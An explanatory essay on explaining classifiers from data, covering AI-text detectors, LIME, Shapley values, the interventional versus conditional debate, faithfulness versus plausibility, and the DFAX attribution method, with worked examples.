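# Explaining classifiers from data, and checking the explanations against human judgement

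## What it means to explain a classifier from data

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as an email to spam or not spam, or a chest X-ray to healthy or diseased. Most classifiers now in use learned their rule from labelled examples, and the rule often consists of millions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Researchers in explainable AI try to supply the reasons afterwards. Some of their methods use the inside of the classifier, and others run it on test inputs and observe the output. A data-driven explanation instead learns which features go with which class from a collection of inputs with predictions, labels or annotations attached. Sometimes this is the only option, for instance when someone has a record of past predictions but cannot run the classifier. The weakness is that the classifier may never use a pattern found in the collection.

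A detector is a classifier that decides whether something is present, such as a disease or, with AI-text detectors, machine authorship. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that several AI-text detectors flagged a writing sample from a ghostwriter with more than twenty years' experience, and notes that a false flag can leave writers with little idea what triggered it. Jacobs, in *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans*, describes a student whose essay on Kurt Vonnegut's story "Harrison Bergeron" was rated 18% AI-written by a checker on a school-issued Chromebook. When the student replaced "devoid" with "without", the score fell to zero.

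One might say that the checker relied on "devoid". If Jacobs's account is right, the swap supports this in the sense that, in this essay, with everything else unchanged, the word made the difference between 18% and zero. The swap does not show that the checker treats "devoid" as a mark of machine writing wherever it appears. The computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch told NPR that many detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a passage is, and in a detector of that kind a word's effect depends on the sentence around it. "Devoid" might also be more common in the machine-written essays in a large collection, but this particular checker could still ignore that pattern. A teacher might instead hear "the checker relied on 'devoid'" as a defence of the verdict. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) separates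 explanations of how an output came about from justifications of why it is correct, and one word in a school essay does very little to justify a verdict.

A feature is a measurable part of an input, such as a word, a pixel or a lab value, or a property of the whole input. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, computed 38 features for every document, including the number of sentences, the share of distinct words and how far a compression program can shrink the text. A feature attribution explains one prediction by giving each feature a score for its part in it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat attribution as a narrow problem within explanation, which also includes rules, examples and statements of what would have changed the prediction. They warn against reading the scores as causal effects, since most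 methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution.

In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) trained a detector on top of RoBERTa, a pre-trained language network, and ran it on 2,000 human-written introductions to Wikipedia articles. It flagged 339 of them as machine text. In the attribution for one flagged entry, the words that pushed the score towards "AI" included "John", "original" and "an", at +0.0149 each. Morloher and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that the detector associates formality and factual density with machine writing, but three small, equal scores are not enough to show that. They acknowledge that they did not measure the statistical evenness of the flagged texts, on which the hypothesis depends, and have not yet added up the scores across all 339.

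### Gradients and local fits

Gradient methods require access to the network's internals and show how its output responds to small changes around one input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a classifier whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. Very close to any one image, a deep network behaves approximately like such a sum, and the weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. One backward pass computes them all. Plotting their sizes gives a saliency map, whose bright pixels are those where a tiny change would move the score most. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that these maps tend to be noisy, and also describes Grad-CAM, a coarser method that combines gradients with the network's internal feature maps.

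Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which does without the internals but requires query access, the ability to run the classifier on inputs of one's own choosing. To explain the verdict on an essay, LIME makes a large number of copies (5,000 in one of their timings), each with a random selection of words deleted. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the output. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, selects a handful of words, and fits a simple formula that predicts the classifier's output from the presence or absence of those words. The formula $g$ is the one that minimises

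$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $z$ a damaged copy of the input $x$, $z'$ the list of words that survive in it, and $\pi_x(z)$ the weight for closeness. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. This is a local fit: it holds near one essay, if it holds at all. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that where the classifier is highly non-linear even in that neighbourhood, there may be no faithful linear formula to find.

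"Why Should I Trust You?" applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME identified "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from message headers, as important to the classifier's decision. "Posting" was predictive because it occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Counting words in the labelled posts is enough to find this pattern, but getting evidence that the classifier had learned it required querying the classifier.

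### The Shapley value

Many attribution methods, data-driven ones included, aim at a quantity from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all orders in which the features can be revealed. With $F$ for the set of all features and $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ are revealed, feature $i$ receives

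$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is what $i$ adds to a given set, and the fraction in front is the share of orderings in which exactly that set comes before $i$.

Suppose a detector has only two features, the words "devoid" and "tapestry". Its score is 0.2 with neither revealed, 0.6 with "devoid" alone, 0.4 with "tapestry" alone and 0.9 with both. "Devoid" adds 0.4 if it is revealed first and 0.5 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. "Tapestry" adds 0.2 if first and 0.3 if second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.7, the difference between the score with both words and the score with neither.

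Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed these values as a common standard under the name SHAP, the method behind the scores for "John" and "original". They proved that, among explanations that express a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Computing the values exactly requires every subset of the features, and twenty features have more than a million subsets, so practical programs sample them or solve a regression much like LIME's with different weights.

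The theorem does not specify $v$. SHAP sets $v$ to the classifier's average output given the revealed features, but the user still has to choose whether to draw values for the hidden features that fit the revealed ones (conditional Shapley values) or to draw them independently of the revealed ones (interventional Shapley values). Shapley regression values, an older method that Lundberg and Lee describe, instead train a new model for every subset of the features and compare the models' predictions. The formula is the same, but it now credits features for helping newly trained models predict the labels, and a classifier already in use may have learned to rely on different features.

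### What the explanation learns from

The same question applies to every data-driven explanation, whether or not it uses Shapley values: what did the collection contain?

Suppose a school has kept two years of essays with the checker's scores but can no longer run the checker. These scores are recorded predictions. A statistician could learn from them that high scores go with "devoid", or with long sentences. This describes the checker's behaviour, since the scores came from the checker, but only on those essays. If the pupils who write "devoid" also write long sentences, the statistician may not be able to tell which of the two the checker responds to. The student's swap was informative because it changed only the word.

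A method trained on true labels instead of the checker's scores uses no information about the checker. If it learns which words mark essays known to be machine-written, it explains the labels, and it applies to a classifier only to the extent that the classifier learned the same thing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes what a model predicts from how it does so, meaning the cues it uses, and stresses that inputs and labels alone are not guaranteed to reveal those cues. In photographs where cars usually stand on highways, the car body and the road both predict the label "car", and a classifier can score well using either. The difference is most awkward when a person is wrongly accused. The checker has classified an essay labelled human as machine-written, so a pattern learned from labels may well point away from the verdict that needs explaining.

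Labels also come from a particular training distribution, the population of inputs and labels that supplied the classifier's training data. Pudasaini and colleagues trained detectors on two benchmark collections. The human texts in one came largely from fiction and from writers told to disguise their style; the other drew on sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit. SHAP ranked very different features as most influential for detectors trained on each collection, and the detectors did much worse on kinds of text they had not been trained on. An explanation of what separates human from machine text in one collection may therefore be correct there but of little use elsewhere.

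Explanations learned from model outputs on masked inputs stay much closer to the classifier. LIME deletes words and collects new outputs for every essay. A data-driven method can instead gather such outputs over a whole collection and train a second program to predict feature scores directly from an essay. Because every output comes from the classifier and the experimenter decides what to hide, the result can explain the model itself. However, masking can affect the outputs in unintended ways. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) points out that accidentally omitted words may help to tell human writing from machine writing. A detector's output on a masked text may therefore depend partly on the gaps.

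A program can also explain a classification by pointing to similar stored examples, such as nine essays in the archive that resemble this one, seven of them machine-written. These examples carry some information about the model if the program compares essays using the classifier's internal representations, but if it compares them by shared vocabulary, the examples reflect the archive and its labels.

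Finally, the collection may contain written reasons. People or other language models annotate the passages that seem to reveal a text's author, and a system learns to produce similar annotations. Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, trained a detector on authorship annotations so that it shows its user the "tells" behind a verdict. A system trained this way learns what an annotator would point to, so it can explain the annotations. It explains the detector's verdict only if the verdict depends on the tells, which the annotations cannot establish.

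### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation drawn from annotations will probably sound right, but it may still be wrong about the classifier. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people.

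An explanation can accurately describe how a classifier works without being very convincing to people. Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023), in *Class Explanations*, trained a classifier to tell Swedish parliamentary speeches by Social Democrats from those by Moderates, after removing most references to parties and people. It was a logistic regression, which multiplies each word feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the weights show exactly how it reaches a decision. Some of the predictive words made political sense, such as "unemployed", but others were "also" and "in particular". Few readers would accept "also" as a sign of party membership, but the classifier did use it. The classifier reached 77% accuracy, compared with 58% and 56% for two human annotators on a sample of 100 speeches. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar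 case, in which the top feature for machine authorship in one logistic-regression detector is frequent use of "the". The feature's weight is exact, but its description comes from another language model and could be wrong.

For the reverse case, Jacovi and Goldberg cite systems in which a separate text generator, trained on explanations people wrote, comments on a model's decisions. If a detector flagged an essay, the generator might comment fluently on stock phrases and a lack of personal detail. This would persuade many teachers, but the generator was not trained to reflect what the detector computed. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst of all in legal settings, such as when a judge reads a prediction of reoffending and mistakes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

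An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg devised a system to show this. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking highlights, so they make better decisions with the system than without it, although none of the highlights reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgements of an explanation's quality measure plausibility and should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether the explanation was faithful would already understand the model. They also reject tests against human-provided correct answers, since an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too. Forward simulation tests whether people can use explanations to predict what the classifier will answer, and the results can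 differ from people's opinions of the explanations. The participants whom Schoenegger and colleagues tested found LIME the most useful method, although it made their predictions of the detectors' answers worse.

Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful an explanation method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, because they do not expect any method to be faithful everywhere. An explanation short enough to read leaves out part of what the model does, and enough searching will turn up an input where the omission matters.

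## Models that give the same answers on different evidence

Faithfulness is easiest to check on a classifier whose rule is short enough to write down. Suppose a detector outputs 1, flagging a text as machine-written, if the text contains word A, and outputs 0 otherwise. The rule does not use word B, but B usually occurs in the same texts as A. Of all texts, 45% contain both words, 45% contain neither, 5% contain only A and 5% contain only B. The detector flags a text that contains both words, and the text's writer wants to know why.

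A Shapley calculation starts from the expected output when neither word is revealed, which is 0.5 because the detector flags half of all texts. When A is revealed, the expected output is 1, regardless of B. The interventional and conditional calculations differ only when B alone is revealed. The interventional calculation samples A independently of B, so A is present half the time and the expected output stays at 0.5. The conditional calculation samples A given B, and since 90% of texts with B also contain A, the expected output is 0.9.

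| | Interventional | Conditional, 90% agreement | Conditional, perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, neither word revealed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output, only A revealed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output, only B revealed | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Output, both revealed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of A** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| **Shapley value of B** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

In the interventional case, A raises the output by 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and B never changes it, so the values are 0.5 and 0. In the conditional case, A adds 0.5 if it comes first but only 0.1 if it comes second, because B has already raised the output to 0.9, so A's average is 0.3. B adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its average is 0.2. Two fifths of the credit therefore goes to a word the detector does not use.

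If the two words always occur together, revealing B is as informative as revealing A, and each receives 0.25. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this case to argue that conditional values are unsuitable for explaining an algorithm. The values violate the Dummy axiom in Sundararajan and Najmi's *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), which requires a feature to score zero if changing it never changes the model's output, whatever the other features are. Shapley's theorem has a similar condition, but it applies to the expected output for each set of revealed features. Revealing B changes that expected output, so the conditional values are consistent with the theorem even though B never affects the detector's output.

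The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used three of the ten available features, but the conditional calculation gave non-zero scores to the other seven as well.

### One explanation for two detectors

A second detector flags a text exactly when B occurs. As long as A and B always appear together, it gives the same output as the first detector on every text. Both detectors have conditional values of 0.25 for A and 0.25 for B. The interventional values are 0.5 for A and 0 for B with the first detector, and 0 for A and 0.5 for B with the second. They differ only because the calculation runs each detector on texts that contain one word without the other, and the population has no such texts.

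The same problem affects Shapley values and any other method that explains a detector only from a record of texts and outputs. The two detectors gave the same output on every text in the record, and the method cannot run them on new texts or look at their code. It therefore has the same information about both and must produce the same explanation for both (or, if it involves chance, the same spread of explanations). But no single explanation is faithful to both detectors, since one uses only A and the other only B, so the method is wrong about at least one of them. If it names A, it is right about the first detector and wrong about the second. If it divides the credit equally, it is wrong about both, at least for a reader who takes the scores to show which words the detector uses.

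The second premise applies to methods that work only from recorded predictions, such as ExplainerPFN, which is meant for models that nobody can query. It also raises the same doubt about DFAX, which defines attribution by how typical a feature is of the predicted class.

Someone who names A as the explanation may well be right, but the record gives no reason to prefer A to B. That reason has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of what this kind of training usually produces. A longer record would not help if A and B occur together in every additional text. At 90% agreement, however, the two detectors disagree on one text in ten, and a single such text in the record is enough to rule one of them out. The conditional values also differ, at 0.3 and 0.2 for the first detector and 0.2 and 0.3 for the second, so they at least rank the right word first.

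With query access, a single edited text can show which word a detector uses, by deleting B, keeping A and checking whether the flag remains. Giving the two detectors different explanations does not violate implementation invariance, an axiom that Sarpong and Commey list. The axiom requires identical attributions for two networks only if they compute the same function, meaning they give the same output for every possible input. The two detectors compute different functions, because they would differ on a text with only one of the words.

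Pairs like this are easy to construct. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, start from the fact that features in real data often constrain one another. Suppose the features satisfy some equation throughout the data. One can then add an expression that always equals zero to the model's formula, which changes the formula without changing any output on the data. If we write A and B as 1 for present and 0 for absent, then B − A is zero in every text, and

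$$A + (B - A) = B$$

turns the first detector into the second. With many features and many constraints, a single set of outputs is compatible with a very large family of formulas. Conditional Shapley values are the same for every member of the family, because the calculation never evaluates the model on anything that could not occur in the data.

### Whether the difference matters

Frye and colleagues regard this as a merit of conditional values, in effect objecting to the third premise. If A and B always occur together, the two detectors will treat every submitted text the same way. Which word the detector "really" uses is then a question about how someone wrote the formula. On their view, the information the detector responds to is what matters, and A and B carry the same information.

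They support the point with an experiment on the 1994 US census records of 49,000 people. They trained a network to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when only the entry for sex changed. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for more than 98.5% of people and was equally accurate. Its interventional Shapley value for sex was zero, but the conditional values were similar for both networks. If the original network's predictions disadvantaged women, the adjusted network's predictions must have done so to nearly the same extent, and an auditor who saw only the interventional value could miss the disadvantage.

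This is a serious objection, but it depends on the population staying as it is. "A and B always occur together" describes texts from a certain period and certain writers. Once pupils hear that A gets essays flagged, some will stop using A but keep using B, and the first detector will miss essays that the second still catches. A new language model might favour B and never use A. Values of 0.25 each don't show which detector will fail. Janzing and colleagues give robustness as one reason for wanting explanations. They note that image classifiers can fail after changes that look minor to people, and that such failures are hard to understand without knowing which features were decisive.

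The same problem arises when one person deliberately edits an essay. A student who wants to clear a flagged essay would conclude from the equal scores that deleting either word might work. But under the first detector, only deleting A removes the flag. A defender of the objection could reply that the relevant population should include edited essays. That seems right, but in this wider population A and B no longer always occur together, so the two detectors no longer always give the same answers, and nobody can tell from a record of unedited essays which detector is in use.

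Fairness can be a reason to use either conditional or interventional values, depending on what the auditor wants to find out. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine an auditor who requires that a certain feature play no role in a model. Even if it plays none, conditional values can give the feature a large score, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it. The auditor in the census example is instead concerned that other entries are standing in for sex. An interventional value of zero is the right answer for the first auditor but could mislead the second. Conditional values could alert the second auditor to a problem, but they would not show whether the network uses the entry for sex or its stand-ins, which require different remedies.

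The objection therefore holds for people who only ask about cases like those already recorded. A school does not need to know whether the checker uses A or B if it only wants to predict which of next term's essays will be flagged and expects those essays to resemble this term's.

### Querying the model on inputs that never occur

Telling the two detectors apart by querying them requires texts that contain only one of the words. If neither word appears without the other in the training data, a detector's output on such texts is an accident of training. A third detector might flag a text only if it contains both words. It matches the other two on the data, but its interventional values for a text with both words are 0.25 and 0.25, because each word affects the output only when the other is present. Training could produce any of the three detectors, and their interventional values would differ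 even though nothing in the training data favoured one over another.

Frye and colleagues consider this the clearest reason to avoid interventional values. The calculation hides some of an image's pixels by replacing them with pixels from other images, and a handwritten digit spliced this way resembles nothing in the training data. Networks are known to behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, and the explanation averages over that behaviour.

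In their most telling experiment, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard program for finding unusual points, separated the two groups perfectly. They then checked whether the explanation of each outlier gave its five highest scores to those five features. With interventional values, a quarter of the explanations failed at the lowest noise level and two thirds failed at the highest. Conditional values failed far less often, because the interventional calculation splices points together, and splicing a point made of zeros with a point made of ones creates the kind of outlier the calculation is supposed to explain.

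The standard of correctness is still open to question, because it comes from how Frye and colleagues generated the data, and a classifier can label every point correctly without using exactly the five features they had in mind. Their comparison of the forest's outputs on spliced and natural points is stronger evidence, because it shows directly that splicing changed the forest's behaviour.

Janzing and colleagues defend interventional values by separating a feature of the object from the number that someone enters into the program. In the world, A and B may occur together because both are habits of the same language model. Inside the program, the inputs are the only causes of the output, and one can set an input without altering the rest. The contribution of A is then a matter of what happens when one sets A and lets the hidden inputs vary as they normally do. In the notation of causal inference,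 with $T$ for the revealed features and $\bar T$ for the hidden ones,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})],$$

where the right-hand side is the interventional calculation. Conditioning on $x_T$ would bring in whatever else tends to be true of objects with those values, which is a fact about the world and not about the program.

Janzing and colleagues also tested the two calculations on linear models, taking the correct score for a feature to be its coefficient times the distance of its value from the average. In one experiment they repeatedly drew four measurements at random from a dataset of smartphone sensor readings and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. Interventional values came closer to the correct scores, but this was nearly inevitable, because the interventional Shapley value for a linear model is by definition that same product.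 Frye and colleagues took their standard from the process that generated the data rather than from the model's formula, and in each experiment the calculation that matched the standard did better.

Conditional values are also harder to compute. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that estimating them directly from the records gives every feature an equal share of the credit if every value is unique, as precise measurements often are. Revealing any one feature then leaves only the record being explained, so the first feature revealed gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders divides it equally. Pooling similar records avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the records have to be. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate over when to use each kind as ongoing and counts the need to estimate conditional expectations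 as a disadvantage of conditional values.

In practice, many users compute whichever kind of value their software uses by default. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used tools default to interventional values, and that available programs for conditional importance still lack confidence intervals with established guarantees. Users' impressions are also a poor guide. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws every hidden feature independently of all the others, which makes impossible combinations even more common.

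### True to the model, true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither calculation is right in general, because people want attributions for different purposes. Interventional values are true to the model, giving credit only to features it uses. Conditional values, which they call observational, are true to the data and also give credit to features that carry the same information as those the model uses.

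Chen and colleagues first trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The interventional value of body mass index was zero. When they included it in the conditional calculation, it received a substantial score and the scores of the other features fell, because body mass index is related to measurements that the model does use. They suggest that conditional values could expose a model that still depends on a sensitive feature through its correlates after someone has removed the feature itself. They add that a plain correlation analysis can also find such correlates.

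Chen and colleagues use loan applications as their example of when an explanation should be true to the model. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change to get a loan, and the answer depends on the bank's model. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by interventional and by conditional Shapley values. They then replaced up to ten features in each order with the population average, recording the predicted log odds of default after each replacement. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The conditional values had spread credit to correlated features that had little or no weight in the model, so changing those features made little difference.

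This result also follows largely from the design. In a logistic regression, setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the feature's interventional value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the connection. The experiment shows what the applicant loses by using the wrong ranking, but the applicants were hypothetical, and real ones can rarely change one entry without changing the rest of their finances.

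In the biological case, researchers who study cancer drugs measure the activity of many genes in patients' samples, train a model to predict the response to a drug, and use the model to decide which genes to investigate. Another equally accurate model would serve them just as well. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated the drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero and tends to keep only a few members of a group of correlated genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. If the Lasso drops an important gene and keeps a close correlate, the important gene's interventional value is zero. That value describes the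 model correctly, but it would lead a researcher to overlook the gene.

Spreading credit gives some of it to genes that are merely correlated with the important ones. This is probably acceptable for a list of candidates to test in the laboratory, but a rejected applicant could spend months improving something the bank's model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues also found a faster alternative to the conditional calculation, which had taken six hours on a laptop. They replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features and took seconds to fit. The interventional values then recovered more of the true genes than they had with the Lasso. They conclude that being true to the model is the better aim in most applications of explainable AI, where the goal is to explain the model itself.

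*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses this distinction when comparing both kinds of Shapley value in a fairness audit on four prediction tasks from US census data.

A further result from Frye and colleagues shows how far an explanation that is true to the data can move away from the model. As a classifier's predictions approach the true probabilities of the labels, the expected output in the conditional calculation approaches

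$$v(S) \to p(y \mid x_S),$$

the probability of label $y$ given the revealed features. The classifier no longer appears in the expression. To check this, they trained a classifier to predict from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs whether a person had ever taken LSD. Averaged over the dataset, its conditional Shapley values agreed with those they obtained by training a separate classifier on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and comparing accuracies. The conditional values of an accurate classifier are therefore largely a description of its labels, and they would be much the same for any other accurate classifier.

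### Six networks fitted to the same ratings

Perfect agreement between two words is an idealisation. *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) examined whether models trained on real data, in this case people's impressions of images, also come to rely on different evidence for similar answers. The study used a public collection of AI-generated pictures that 25 participants had rated for quality and, separately, for authenticity, meaning how natural the picture looked as opposed to AI-generated. Excluding categories such as illustrations, which nobody would expect to look real, left 1,367 images.

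They took six image networks trained by other researchers, kept their internal features fixed, and fitted a small network on top of each to predict the authenticity ratings. They did this ten times per architecture, with different random starting points and divisions of the images. The models output a score instead of a class, but the question of what they rely on is the same.

Because raters disagree, no model can match their average perfectly. Re Depaolini and Hasson estimated the noise ceiling, the highest correlation with the ratings that a model could reach, at 0.82. They say several architectures reach about 80% of that ceiling, but by their figures only Barlow Twins and DenseNet161 come close, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.63. The other four have correlations between 0.50 and 0.56.

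Authenticity and quality were strongly correlated, at 0.84, much like words A and B, so a model could predict authenticity ratings fairly well by estimating quality alone. To find out which models did so, Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part of the ratings and predictions that quality could account for and correlated what was left. The remaining correlation was 0.01 and 0.03 for the two VGG networks, which is indistinguishable from zero, and between 0.15 and 0.24 for the other four models. EfficientNetB3 was slightly less accurate overall than either VGG network, at 0.50 against 0.54 and 0.56, but it had learned something specific to authenticity, with a remaining correlation of 0.20. Overall accuracy did not reveal this difference. Most of the accuracy of all six models came from quality, however, so they differed in degree.

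The researchers then mapped the image regions that influenced each prediction. They used Grad-CAM, LIME applied to patches of similar colour and texture, and a masking method that blanks out squares of three sizes around every pixel and records how the score changes. Maps from different training runs of the same architecture were similar, with average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 for Grad-CAM and 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME. Between architectures, agreement was low to moderate for Grad-CAM, low for LIME and close to zero for masking, except between the two VGG networks, where the masking correlation was 0.35. Agreement varied widely around these averages, and on some images the maps from different architectures were quite similar.

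All three methods have access to the model, either through its gradients or by running it on altered images, so the weak agreement cannot be due to explaining from a fixed record of predictions. It may partly reflect faults in the methods. LIME's simple formulas accounted for only about 44% to 60% of the variation in the models' outputs on the altered images. Blanked-out squares are the kind of unnatural input that Frye and colleagues warn about. Re Depaolini and Hasson did not run formal checks of whether the maps respond to the models as they should. The evidence about the VGG networks is firmer because it comes from the predictions and ratings, not the maps.

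The maps were stable within each architecture, but the underlying networks stayed fixed. The ten runs could differ only in how the small added network combined the same features. Their stability shows that this last step is repeatable, though retraining an entire network could produce more variation.

Re Depaolini and Hasson were mainly interested in the raters. Researchers who want to know which cues make a picture look authentic often fit a network to people's ratings and then examine what the network uses. The raters then take the place of the detector whose workings cannot be inspected, and the network is an explanation learned from their recorded answers. Six networks fitted to the same answers highlighted different parts of the same pictures. At most some of those highlighted regions can show what the raters responded to, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings. Re Depaolini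 and Hasson conclude that such explanations are weak evidence about how people reach their judgements, even when the network predicts those judgements well.

Unlike the two detectors, the networks did not give identical answers. When Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the predictions of all 60 models, the correlation with the ratings rose to 0.73, higher than any architecture achieved alone. Averaging could not have helped if the models had all made the same predictions, so some of the differences in evidence must have affected the outputs. A large enough record of those outputs might reveal these differences.

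## Scoring features by how typical they are of the predicted class

DFAX (Distributional Feature Attribution eXplanations) works from a collection of inputs and the classes that a classifier predicted for them. Li and Ting (2026) designed it in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* after concluding that the field had never formally defined feature attribution. Their definition gives each feature a score for how much its value influenced the classifier's prediction. It requires the method to compute these scores from an unmodified dataset drawn from the same population as the classifier's training data and the input being explained.

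Unmodified data may not reveal a value's influence, and they cannot do so for two detectors that agree on every natural text. Yet Li and Ting judge other methods only by whether they use unmodified data. LIME and the usual programs for Shapley values fail this test because they rely on artificial records. Shapley regression values pass, but the retraining they require is rarely feasible. DLIME, MAPLE and SLISE also pass because they fit simple formulas to real records. DLIME, for example, groups the training data into clusters and fits a linear formula to the cluster around the input. Li and Ting object that this ignores most of the data.

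Like Frye and colleagues, they think a classifier's behaviour on records that could never occur is irrelevant to how it works on the data it was built for. They accept that LIME and sampled Shapley values have a different aim, to describe the classifier over the whole input space, but see few practical uses for such a description.

### A difference between two densities

Suppose a checker has flagged an essay, and one of the features is average sentence length. DFAX measures how common sentence lengths like this one are among the stored essays that the checker flagged, and how common they are among the rest. It does this with a kernel density estimate, a kind of count in which close values weigh more than distant ones:

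$$K(x^*\mid X)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\kappa(x^*,x),\qquad \kappa(x^*,x)=e^{-\gamma(x^*-x)^2}.$$

Here $x^*$ is the essay's sentence length, $X$ the set of stored lengths, and $\gamma$ a setting that controls how close a value must be to count. (A normalising constant would multiply every score equally, so it would not change the ranking.) Li and Ting first rescale every feature to a standard deviation of 1. With $\gamma=1$, a stored essay with the same sentence length counts as 1, an essay one standard deviation away as 0.37, and an essay two standard deviations away as 0.02.

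The score of feature $s$ is the density of its value among inputs with the same predicted class $y^*$, minus its density among all other inputs:

$$I(x^*,s)=K^s(x^*\mid X_{y^*})-K^s(x^*\mid X\setminus X_{y^*}).$$

If the essay's sentence length has a density of 0.6 among flagged essays and 0.2 among the rest, sentence length scores 0.4. When $\gamma$ is very large, only identical values count, so the score is the difference between two proportions. If the detector uses only word A, and word B agrees with A 90% of the time, then A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.8 in a text with both words.

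Once the predictions are stored, DFAX doesn't need to query the classifier, which helps when the classifier takes a lot of computation to run or its owner keeps it private. It uses the whole collection, so there is no neighbourhood size to choose, a choice local methods are often sensitive to. It is also fast because most of the sum can be computed in advance. Li and Ting timed it on three datasets and found it faster than every method they compared it with, often by orders of magnitude.

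A feature's score depends only on its own value, the predicted class and the stored record, so "devoid" gets the same score in every flagged essay, regardless of the sentence it appears in. DFAX also uses the predicted classes and not their probabilities, so an essay that the checker barely flagged counts as much as one it flagged with near certainty. *CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) also ranks features by comparing density estimates, but it takes the densities from counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the input generated for the purpose. Li and Ting's definition would rule this out.

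### Deletion and insertion scores

Li and Ting compared DFAX with other methods using two measures from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). The deletion score tests a ranking of features by masking them one at a time, starting with the one ranked most important, and recording the classifier's probability for the predicted class after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which amounts to the average probability over the steps. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so lower is better. The insertion score starts with every feature masked and restores them in the same order, so higher is better.

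Suppose a detector gives a three-word text a probability of 0.9. Masking the words in the order of a good ranking lowers this to 0.4, then 0.3, then 0.2, an average of 0.3. If a bad ranking puts the decisive word last, the probabilities might be 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, an average of 0.57.

Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to keep human judgement out of the test, so they compute both scores by running the classifier.

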